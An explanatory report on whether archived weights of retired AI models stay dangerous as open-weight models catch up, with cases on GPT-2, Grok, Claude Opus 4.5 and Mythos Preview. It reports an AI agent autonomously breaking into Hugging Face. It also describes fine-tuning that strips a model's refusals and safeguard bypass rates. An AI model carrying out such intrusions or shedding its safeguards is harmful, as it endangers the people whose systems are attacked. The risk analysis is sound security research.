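# Whether retired AI models become less hazardous as the frontier advances

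## What is kept when a model is retired, and how its danger is measured

A large trained AI model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that training adjusted until the model produced useful outputs. Anyone who has the file and suitable computers can run the model. AI companies replace their models often. When a company retires a model, it stops offering it for use but often keeps the file, which must then stay secret for as long as it exists. Meanwhile, stronger models appear every few months, and some developers publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download. It is therefore an open question how much the secrecy of an old file matters. A stolen copy may still help someone do serious harm, or it may give a criminal nothing that a free download would not.

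### The file that remains

Weights attract thieves because they contain the result of all the expensive work that goes into a model. The American research institute RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Rebuilding such a model from scratch requires computing power, training data and engineering methods. By RAND's count, a person who already has the weights needs only the model's architecture (its layout before training begins) and the computing power to run it, which RAND put at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The need for the architecture is a weak barrier because many employees know it and a thief might infer it from the weights.

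Retirement ends access to a model but leaves its weights unchanged. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, which lists the status of its Claude models, defines a retired model as one that is no longer available for use. Requests to it fail. The company gives at least 60 days' notice and says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was retired on November 30, 2026. Partner platforms such as Amazon Bedrock set their own retirement dates, so access may not end everywhere at once. Anthropic keeps the weights in storage and has pledged in its *deprecation commitments* to preserve them for at least the company's lifetime. It hopes to offer past models to the public again some day.

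Retirement leaves a model's file unchanged, so it is just as useful to a thief the day after as the day before. However, retirement can make the file easier to protect. RAND points out that customers expect a commercial model to be online at all hours, which limits how far its developer can isolate it. A retired model has no customers, so its developer can in principle store it offline.

### What a thief escapes

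Customers of a hosted service have no access to the model's weights. Their requests go to the company's computers, where filters check inputs and outputs, and the company can monitor for abuse and close accounts. The model itself is also trained to refuse harmful requests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens to these safeguards once other people hold the weights. The paper is about models that developers publish on purpose, but someone who steals a model's weights is in much the same position as someone who downloads published ones.

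The filters run outside the model, so the holder can leave them off. The refusals are part of the weights, so removing them takes fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have defeated leading methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on as few as ten unrelated examples. Monitoring and bans don't work on a private copy because both need a central point through which requests pass.

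A developer whose weights leak will be unable to shut down the systems that others build from them, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). A developer can roll back a model only on computers it controls. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it returned to an earlier version of GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm.

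A stolen closed model could be more dangerous than an open-weight model of equal ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that stolen weights would carry the risks of open ones "but potentially without any of the mitigations". A developer who plans to publish a model's weights can prepare for hostile users, for instance by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, while one who expects to keep the weights private may rely on external filters and monitoring, which no longer apply once the weights are stolen. Two models with the same benchmark scores may therefore differ in how much dangerous knowledge a thief can get out of them.

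The same report identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, which counts leaks, had by 2024 identified one clear case, and perhaps a second, of a leading model permanently leaving its developer's control. It cites press reports on a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The distinction between theft and leaks matters little for what follows, so "theft" here covers both.

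Who could use the file is another matter. Tse and colleagues sort attackers into four groups:

- ordinary users, who rely on ready-made tools;
- skilled developers working with a single machine;
- professional teams, who can retrain a model fully;
- actors with money, data and computing power comparable to a developer's.

Most people on this list lack the hardware and skill to run and retrain the largest models. But a professional team can remove a model's refusals and post the result, which an ordinary user then only needs to download.

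### A formula for the added harm

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. A particular model's risk can be measured as absolute or marginal. Absolute risk is the total risk from the model, compared with a world without it or anything similar. Marginal risk is the difference in risk relative to some baseline, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. For an archived model, the natural baseline is what attackers can already get, but developers disagree on whether a baseline should include existing AI models, as *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes.

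Applied to a file that someone might steal, the marginal view comes to this:

> expected added harm = chance of theft × (attacker's success with the stolen model − success with the best alternative the same attacker can get) × harm if the attack succeeds

The chance of theft is measured over a stated period, such as a year. The difference in brackets is the marginal uplift, in percentage points. It is a graded version of a test that Koessler and colleagues borrow from law, which is whether the harm would have occurred without the model. The absolute version uses the attacker's chance of success without any AI in place of the chance with the best alternative.

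A state laboratory and a lone amateur have different alternatives, so the comparison has to be for "the same attacker", and an analyst has to apply the formula separately to each kind of attacker and add up the results. Success "with the stolen model" has to mean success with that model plus everything else the attacker can get. Otherwise the bracketed term could be negative, which makes no sense because an attacker who finds the old model inferior will just use something better.

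The relevant comparison for a retired model is the best model an attacker can use without safeguards, which is usually an open-weight model. The most common mistake is likely to be comparing it with the best models on the market, which can make it seem obsolete even though those models are mostly closed and have safeguards. In an incident from July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, and its staff wanted AI help in analysing the attack. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* reports that they first turned to leading commercial models, whose guardrails blocked the requests because the material contained real attack code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) records that they then ran the analysis on their own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. An attacker with the same material could expect the same refusals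 and could also switch to an open-weight model.

Guarded frontier models are still a partial alternative for attackers, because safeguards fail. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) puts the success rate of sophisticated attackers at around half when they get ten attempts at bypassing safeguards. But building a weapon or carrying out a break-in may take many requests, and the company monitoring them can close the account. How much to count guarded models as an alternative is therefore a matter of judgement. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI compared a model whose weights it was preparing to publish with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that lacked the usual refusals. The o3 version represented the most an attacker could get from a closed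 model by tricking it. This upper limit is useful to know, but using it as the baseline understates the marginal risk, because most attackers would get less from a closed model.

To apply the formula to invented numbers, suppose that a certain kind of attacker succeeds 1% of the time with no AI, 4% of the time with the best open-weight model and 5% of the time with the stolen model. The stolen model's absolute uplift is 4 percentage points and its marginal uplift is 1 point. If the chance of theft is 2% a year and a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the expected added harm is 0.02 × 0.01 × 1,000, or 0.2 deaths a year for each such attacker. Using absolute uplift instead gives 0.8. If open-weight models improve until they also give a 5% success rate, the marginal uplift and the expected added harm both fall to zero, however badly the company guards its archive, while the absolute uplift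 stays at 4 points.

The old model's added danger fell to zero even though its file did not change. Among 100 such attackers who never stole anything, the expected number of successes rose from four to five, because what made the old model dangerous is now available to everyone for free.

Percentage points are the right unit for measuring increases in risk. A rise from 4% to 5% and a rise from 0.004% to 0.005% are both 25% increases, but the second has a thousandth of the consequences. Similarly, Koessler and colleagues point out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

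### Two claims about old weights

According to the first claim, retired models do become less hazardous, and their security should be reduced to match. Guarding a file makes people safer only if it denies an attacker something. RAND holds that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that its developer has made public, and a retired model is in nearly the same position if free models match it in every harmful use. Guards, audits and isolated storage for such a file protect nobody, and the same money and staff could go to the newest models, whose theft would change what attackers can do. Tse and colleagues apply the same principle to open releases, arguing that one more model with a capability adds minimal risk if that capability is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind their framework, publishes open-weight models and has an interest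 in this principle, but that doesn't affect its logic.

Williams and colleagues list three conditions under which one more unguarded model would leave the risk of misuse unchanged. Bad actors must know about the existing alternative, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. They had in mind companies that relax safeguards on models still in service, where an unskilled attacker may just use the most famous product. The first two conditions are more likely to hold for theft, since a group that can break into an AI company can presumably also find and run a publicly available model. The third is still unlikely to hold, because an old model that is no better than the open ones overall may be better at one step of an attack, and the thief can use it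 for that step alone.

The second claim is that a model's danger depends on what it enables, and that other people's recklessness does not reduce it. *marginal risk is bs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance every month of starting a pandemic. If that laboratory learned of another that was just as careless, nobody would think its own conduct had become acceptable. The essay adds that marginal increases accumulate, so ten companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month have together raised it by 10%. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each decision looks justified and nobody notices the total.

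The essay concedes in a footnote that such harms are partly overdetermined. A commenter illustrates this with developers who each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 72% with one developer, 86.4% with two and 89.28% with three, so the third adds less than 3 points. The commenter was writing about AI that escapes control, but the same reasoning applies to stolen weights. It favours the first claim, because once one unguarded model of a given ability is loose, a second of the same kind adds little danger.

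This reasoning can fail when companies expect each other's models to leak. Suppose that two companies each hold a retired model that gives attackers a 5% success rate, while open models give 4%. Each company expects the other's file to leak, concludes that a leak of its own would add nothing, and stops protecting it. Both files leak, and attackers' success rate rises to 5%. Each company was right that its own leak added nothing given the other's, but the rate would have stayed at 4% if both had kept their files protected. It therefore seems right to use the marginal measure to decide whether one archived file still needs protection, but to count as alternatives only models that attackers can get today, not those that someone expects to leak. How much total danger a society should accept is a separate question, which needs the absolute measure.

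### What moves each term

None of the terms stays still after a model retires. The table carries the invented example forward.

| Situation (invented figures) | No AI | Best open model | Stolen model | Marginal uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of retirement | 1% | 4% | 5% | 1 point | 4 points |
| Open models catch up | 1% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 4 points |
| Defences improve instead and halve every rate | 0.5% | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 2 points |
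| Open models catch up, then new training lifts the old model by 2 points | 1% | 5% | 7% | 2 points | 6 points |

The arrival of better alternatives is the most predictable of these changes. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 6 to 12 months. Anthropic retired the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 dated September 29, 2025, after 14 months. By those estimates, open models would by then have matched its average performance on general benchmarks, but not necessarily the particular ability an attacker cares about. Published weights cannot be recalled, so the formula's term for alternatives can hardly reverse.

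Better defences lower an attacker's chance of success whichever model the attacker uses, so they also reduce the absolute risk, which better alternatives never do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences as one example. Other measures, such as vaccine stockpiles and offline backups, are meant to limit the harm a successful attack does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little concrete evidence so far on how well any of these measures work against AI-assisted attacks.

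New training methods can make a retired model more dangerous, because a thief could apply fine-tuning techniques invented years after its retirement to the archived weights. Those techniques will also work on open-weight models, so the marginal uplift grows only if the stolen model responds better than the open ones do. Cheaper hardware can also increase the uplift. For an attacker who cannot afford to run the stolen model, the uplift is zero, and it becomes positive once the price falls far enough, unless the same fall in price has made an equally good open model affordable.

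Stronger attackers raise the chance of theft. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 and carried out the whole operation by itself. DW reported that OpenAI admitted its own models were behind it, including one it had not yet released. A company that secured a retired model against the attackers of 2024 has to keep improving its security to stop attackers like this one. The risk also accumulates over time. If the chance of theft stayed at 1% a year, another invented figure, the chance that someone would steal the file within 20 years would be about 18%. However, thieves have less reason to try to steal a model that offers little more than one they can download for free.

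## GPT-2: withheld as dangerous in 2019, cheap to rebuild today

GPT-2 is the clearest example of a model that its developer once guarded and that is no longer worth stealing. OpenAI announced the language model on February 14, 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The company published a much smaller version at first and withheld the full one until that November. The full weights have been free to download ever since.

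### What OpenAI feared

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or faked posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). None of these requires secret knowledge or writing better than a person's. The worry was that a machine would make such writing almost free, so any help to malicious users would come from lower cost and greater volume.

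GPT-2's output was uneven. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects that its training data covered heavily, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

OpenAI withheld the training code and dataset along with the weights, though it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It expected the secrecy to lose its value, since it acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce and publish the model. It hoped only to limit how many could do so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

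### Nine months of staged release

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes. The first had 124 million parameters, which MIT Technology Review put at 8% of the full model. A version with 355 million followed in May 2019, one with 774 million in August, and the full model in November. OpenAI thought the May model was riskier than the first, but justified releasing it partly by its belief that many groups could already train something similar.

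OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported in August that the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. But nobody had published a model of the full size. Hugging Face held back its large model, as did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington. Since attackers could not download these private replicas, the best substitute for anyone unable to train a model was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. A thief who stole the full model that month would therefore have gained an advantage.

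A survey that Cornell University ran for OpenAI suggests that the gain would have been small. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that people rated the credibility of GPT-2's text, on average, at 6.07 out of 10 for the medium model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI said that the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. The survey comes close to measuring marginal uplift, although readers can find an article credible without being harmed by it.

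Other findings were less comforting. In an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's output. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and generated synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that extremists could adapt the model, but did not establish whether any would do so.

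OpenAI also worked on detection, but the nine months produced useful research rather than a reliable defence. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low for a detector working alone. In August it had estimated that a practical system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Small error rates matter because detectors check so much human writing. If machines write one post in every 100, a detector that is right 95% of the time about both kinds will catch 95 of the 100 machine-written posts in a sample of 10,000, but it will also flag 495 written by people. People will therefore have written about five in six of the flagged posts, compared with about one in eleven at 99.9% accuracy.

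A staged release also depends on keeping the larger versions secret until they are released. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, contrasts GPT-2 with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI first offered that model only as a hosted service, but its weights leaked 12 days later.

### From $43,000 to about $40

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has worked on rebuilding GPT-2 as cheaply as possible. Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, estimates that the original training run cost about $43,000, the price of renting 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. The estimate excludes salaries, failed experiments and data collection.

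Karpathy's 2024 reproduction used llm.c, a training program written in C and CUDA, to train a full-size model in 24 hours on a single machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). In October 2025 Karpathy released nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code for training a small chatbot from scratch. In *nanochat*, the software developer Simon Willison relayed the first estimate that training a model slightly better than GPT-2 would take 12 hours on the same kind of machine, at around $24 an hour.

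The time then fell quickly. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the project's own page, lists a run of about two hours by early March 2026. It adds that the cost could drop to around $15 on a "spot" machine, which a cloud company rents out cheaply because it can reclaim it at short notice. nanochat's *Leaderboard* credits AI agents with all the changes that then cut the time to 1.80 hours, and Karpathy described a second round of agent-found changes that brought it to 1.65 hours in an online exchange (achierius and karpathy, 2026). RepoPilot, a site that summarises code projects, dates the 1.65-hour record, the latest it lists, to March 14, 2026.

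| Date | Training run | Hardware | Hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's original GPT-2 | 32 TPU v3 chips | 168 | $43,000 |
| July 2024 | llm.c | 8 H100 chips | 24 | $672 |
| October 2025 | nanochat at launch | 8 H100 chips | 12 | $288 |
| January 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 3.04 | $73 |
| Early March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 2.02 | $48 |
| Mid-March 2026 | nanochat | 8 H100 chips | 1.65 | $40 |

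The October 2025 and mid-March 2026 costs are the hours multiplied by $24 an hour. At $40, the cost is about a thousandth of what it was in 2019. Karpathy attributes the savings to better chips, software, training algorithms and data. When the cost was $73, he estimated that it had been falling by a factor of about 2.5 every year (quoted in Willison, 2026).

The nanochat models are separate models, not copies of GPT-2. They count as better because they beat its score of 0.2565 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests. When Karpathy ran the early March recipe seven times, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268 and three fell short of GPT-2's, so someone following that recipe might have to pay for a second run.

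### What a stolen copy would be worth

Anyone who stole OpenAI's copy of GPT-2 today would get the same weights that everyone else can download, so the marginal uplift is zero for every attacker at every step of an attack. Average benchmark scores could not establish the same for an old model whose weights are still secret.

The low cost of rebuilding GPT-2 is a second reason not to steal it, since theft makes no sense if building an equally good model costs less. In 2019, a replacement cost $43,000 and also required skilled staff and a dataset like the one OpenAI had withheld. Today the code and data are public, and a rebuild costs about two hours' rental of one machine. Even if every public copy of GPT-2 disappeared, guarding OpenAI's copy would do almost nothing to keep attackers from getting an equivalent model.

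GPT-2's marginal uplift reached zero in November 2019 because OpenAI published the model, years before it became cheap to rebuild. Other developers had been releasing larger models since August. A company that keeps its retired models secret cannot count on publication to remove their uplift, and a modern model may take much longer to become cheap to rebuild. A small company could already afford to train GPT-2 when it was new. RAND put the cost of training GPT-4 at $78 million, and after a 600-fold reduction, which took seven years for GPT-2, it would still cost $130,000.

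Large models may not follow the same curve. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied a related contest to train a model as good as the smallest GPT-2 in the least time. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records. METR warns that training a model with 124 million parameters is probably very different from training one with more than 100 billion.

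### Whether the fear was well founded

GPT-2 would be a more reassuring precedent if it had clearly been dangerous, but many researchers doubted this at the time. A day after the announcement, Howard (2019) wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academics working on language had reacted mostly negatively, with some saying that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was holding it back to attract attention.

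In November 2019 OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no instances of misuse. This is some evidence of low risk, but it is limited. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat, and convincing fake text is hard to notice. The full model was also not public during the preceding nine months, so this evidence mainly concerns the smaller versions.

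The danger from GPT-2 was probably modest. A propagandist using it needed someone to sort good samples from bad, and nobody showed that this was much cheaper than paying people to write. OpenAI had better grounds for worrying about later models. It expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent, which it has. Free models now write fluently on subjects where GPT-2 produced nonsense, so spammers ignore GPT-2. Detection has probably become harder too, since OpenAI had already found that text from larger models was more difficult to classify. The harm OpenAI feared is now easier to cause, but GPT-2 no longer adds to the risk because better models are freely available.

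GPT-2 was never a serious hazard, so its history cannot show that serious hazards fade. But the argument about theft does not depend on how serious the hazard was. If a stolen model gives an attacker no marginal uplift, the theft adds no harm, whether the attacker wants to send spam or start an epidemic. It is less clear whether the uplift would ever reach zero for a model that could help kill people. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 after its partners had found little to fear from the last increase in size. A company with alarming results would have had good reason to withhold its model. The uplift could then reach zero only through other developers' open-weight models, and researchers have measured how quickly those catch up in hacking.

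### xAI's old Grok models

Elon Musk's company xAI, now SpaceXAI, has published older models without any comparable process. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reports that the company open-sources its previous generation of models once newer versions have stabilised. It has released the weights of two models this way so far.

Grok-1 was released first, on March 17, 2024. *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (Willison, 2024) describes a 314-billion-parameter model with a download size of about 318 gigabytes, a permissive licence and very little information about its training data. xAI said it had not fine-tuned the model for any particular task, so the model presumably had no trained refusals for an attacker to remove.

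The second release came in August 2025. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* identifies it as xAI's top model of 2024, which Musk called Grok 2.5. The files total about 500 gigabytes and need eight graphics processors to run, according to Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source*, so most home users can't run the model. Its licence restricts commercial use and forbids using the model to train other large AI models, but those terms don't stop criminals.

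Musk said at the time that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, and answered "Yes" when someone asked about it again in February 2026. There was still no public sign of its weights in late 2026. In July, SpaceXAI released the source code of its coding agent, which contains no model weights (*Grok Build is Now Open Source*, 2026). By August, its newest model was Grok 4.6 (SiliconANGLE, *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

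Neither release of weights appears to have come with a published risk assessment. The European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry records that xAI provided the weights without training code or any information about the data. Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* noted that earlier Grok versions had produced hateful and conspiratorial text, and that the company had needed to fix those versions.

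Waiting until a successor is ready is a poor test of whether an old model is safe to publish, because the successor is closed. The old model should be compared with other open-weight models. Grok 2.5 probably passed that comparison anyway, since by August 2025 anyone could download DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, all newer and probably stronger. But this is a guess based on general ability, and xAI published nothing showing that it had checked the abilities an attacker would want. The guess would be riskier for Grok 3, which xAI trained with about 200,000 graphics processors.

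## Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview: how fast open models match closed ones at hacking

General benchmark scores are only weak evidence of whether a free model could replace a stolen one in an attack. Hacking tests are more direct, because a computer can confirm whether a model broke into a practice system. On these tests, open-weight models matched Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.5 long before its retirement date, but in late 2026 they were probably still behind the company's Claude Mythos Preview, which is much better at hacking.

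### The UK institute's tests

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a detailed comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, because each was a contender for the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out. For each, AISI looked for the closed models with the most similar results and counted the months between their releases and its own.

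The first test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Someone with a technical job but little security knowledge could usually do 18 of them, while 8 require at least ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at every task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest hacking models released four months earlier, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The same closed models were the nearest matches when AISI ran its full suite of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens per task.

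The second test, "The Last Ones", simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did not get even as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leading models at hacking.

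AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or because they lost track of a long plan. The difference matters because a skilled attacker can keep a model on plan, but an unskilled attacker cannot supply a technique that the model lacks.

Across the two tests, the open models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

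The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. These comparisons are loose, because a thief would pay for hardware rather than list prices, which include a profit margin. But they give little reason to think that a stolen Opus model would be cheaper to run than an open one.

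AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. The networks are also easier than most real targets, since nobody defends them and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this hardly affected the testing because AISI asked again.

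### Why the estimates differ

Other groups have measured the same lag and got different results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one general index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January, compared with three months in its October 2025 estimate. In October 2026, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a separate Epoch index and found a longer lag for hacking alone.

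By contrast, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the model lagged less at hacking than it did overall. GLM-5.2 matched the four-month-old Opus 4.6 at hacking, but overall it matched only OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed level it reached | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
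| UK short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK network attack | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| US hacking assessment | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| US overall assessment | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch general index | best available, January to May 2026 | closed frontier | 4 months on average |
| Epoch hacking index | GLM-5.3 | closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |

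Much of the variation in estimates of the lag comes from the choice of tasks. Open models do better on short problems than on long operations, and they take longer to match closed models at some skills than at others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble furniture from photographs.

The lag also depends on when it is measured. AISI and CAISI compared release dates, which gives the lag on the day a strong open model comes out. The lag then grows until the next one is released. GLM-5.2 was a little over four months behind Opus 4.6 on June 16, 2026. By July 27, when Moonshot AI was due to publish the weights of its stronger Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 was more than five and a half months behind. Epoch's general figure is an average over several months, so it includes some of this added lag.

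A lag in months also doesn't measure the gap in ability. Closed models made an unusually big jump in April 2026, so an open model that was four months behind in June matched closed models from before that jump. The gap can also vary widely by task, as CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview show. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems and Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 91.4% and 92.9%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. An average over all these tests would greatly understate the gap in hacking ability.

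The same problem can arise within a single hacking score. ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program or reading memory that should be off limits. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 a score of 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. An attacker who needs code execution would gain a great deal from one of those closed models, even though Kimi K3's score makes it look partway there.

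### Claude Opus 4.5: matched seven months before retirement

Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, scored slightly higher on Epoch's general index on April 20, 2026, with 151.6 points to 149.9, although the margins of error overlap. At about the same time, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, released on June 16, then matched Opus 4.5 on the simulated network, where open models had lagged most.

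On November 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would retire the model on January 22, 2027. By then, attackers will have been able to download a model equally good at hacking for more than seven months. Better downloadable models have since been released. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the simulated network on average, slightly beyond the 16 steps AISI recorded for Opus 4.6.

For Opus 4.5, the bracketed term in the formula for added harm was already close to zero for most attackers in the summer of 2026, while the model was still on sale. Theft of the weights would have done the most damage in the model's first five to seven months. Tight security matters most in that period, when the weights also have to be on computers that serve customers.

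Opus 4.5 isn't unusual in this respect. Claude Opus 4 retired after nearly 13 months and Opus 4.1 after 12, while even the longer lags AISI measured between closed and open models in 2025 were no more than 10 months. As long as a company keeps its models in service for a year or more and open models stay this close behind, open models will usually match the company's models at hacking by the time it retires them.

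Attackers who cannot afford the machines that GLM-5.2 needs would have to use a smaller model. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If that pattern holds, someone with a good home computer could run a model with roughly Opus 4.5's general ability by about November 2026. Hacking ability may take longer to reach small models, but an attacker with only a home computer could hardly run a stolen copy of Opus 4.5 either.

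Some added risk may remain, because Opus 4.5 could still be better at a particular hacking technique. AISI matched the models on average performance, and only eight of its short tasks were at expert level. The match also covers only hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Biological misuse in particular needs its own assessment because defences there improve more slowly. A group able to break into Anthropic would still have little reason to steal Opus 4.5's weights for hacking.

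### Mythos Preview: nearly matched

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete the simulated network attack from start to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 of the 32 steps. It also solved 73% of expert-level tasks of a kind that no model could complete before April 2025. It failed to complete an attack on a second simulated network, built around industrial equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network.

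Anthropic gave only selected defenders access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair software before attackers had anything similar. OpenAI reached much the same level within weeks with GPT-5.5, which is also closed. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on AISI's hardest short tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the network attack in two of ten attempts.

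In July AISI cautioned that the steady progress of open models so far did not show whether they would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Anthropic had already deprecated Mythos Preview on June 9, nine weeks after announcing it. The model still worked, but Anthropic no longer recommended it and has yet to set a retirement date. If Anthropic had retired it that day, the archived file would have been far more useful to a hacker than any open model. GLM-5.2, released a week later, scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

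Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. It completed the simulated network once in ten attempts, compared with three times for Mythos Preview, but it was still well behind at writing attacks because it did not achieve code execution.

GLM-5.3 came much closer. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai trained it specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise hacking in controlled environments. Z.ai announced the model on August 14 but held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's capabilities. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, more than double its predecessor's score.

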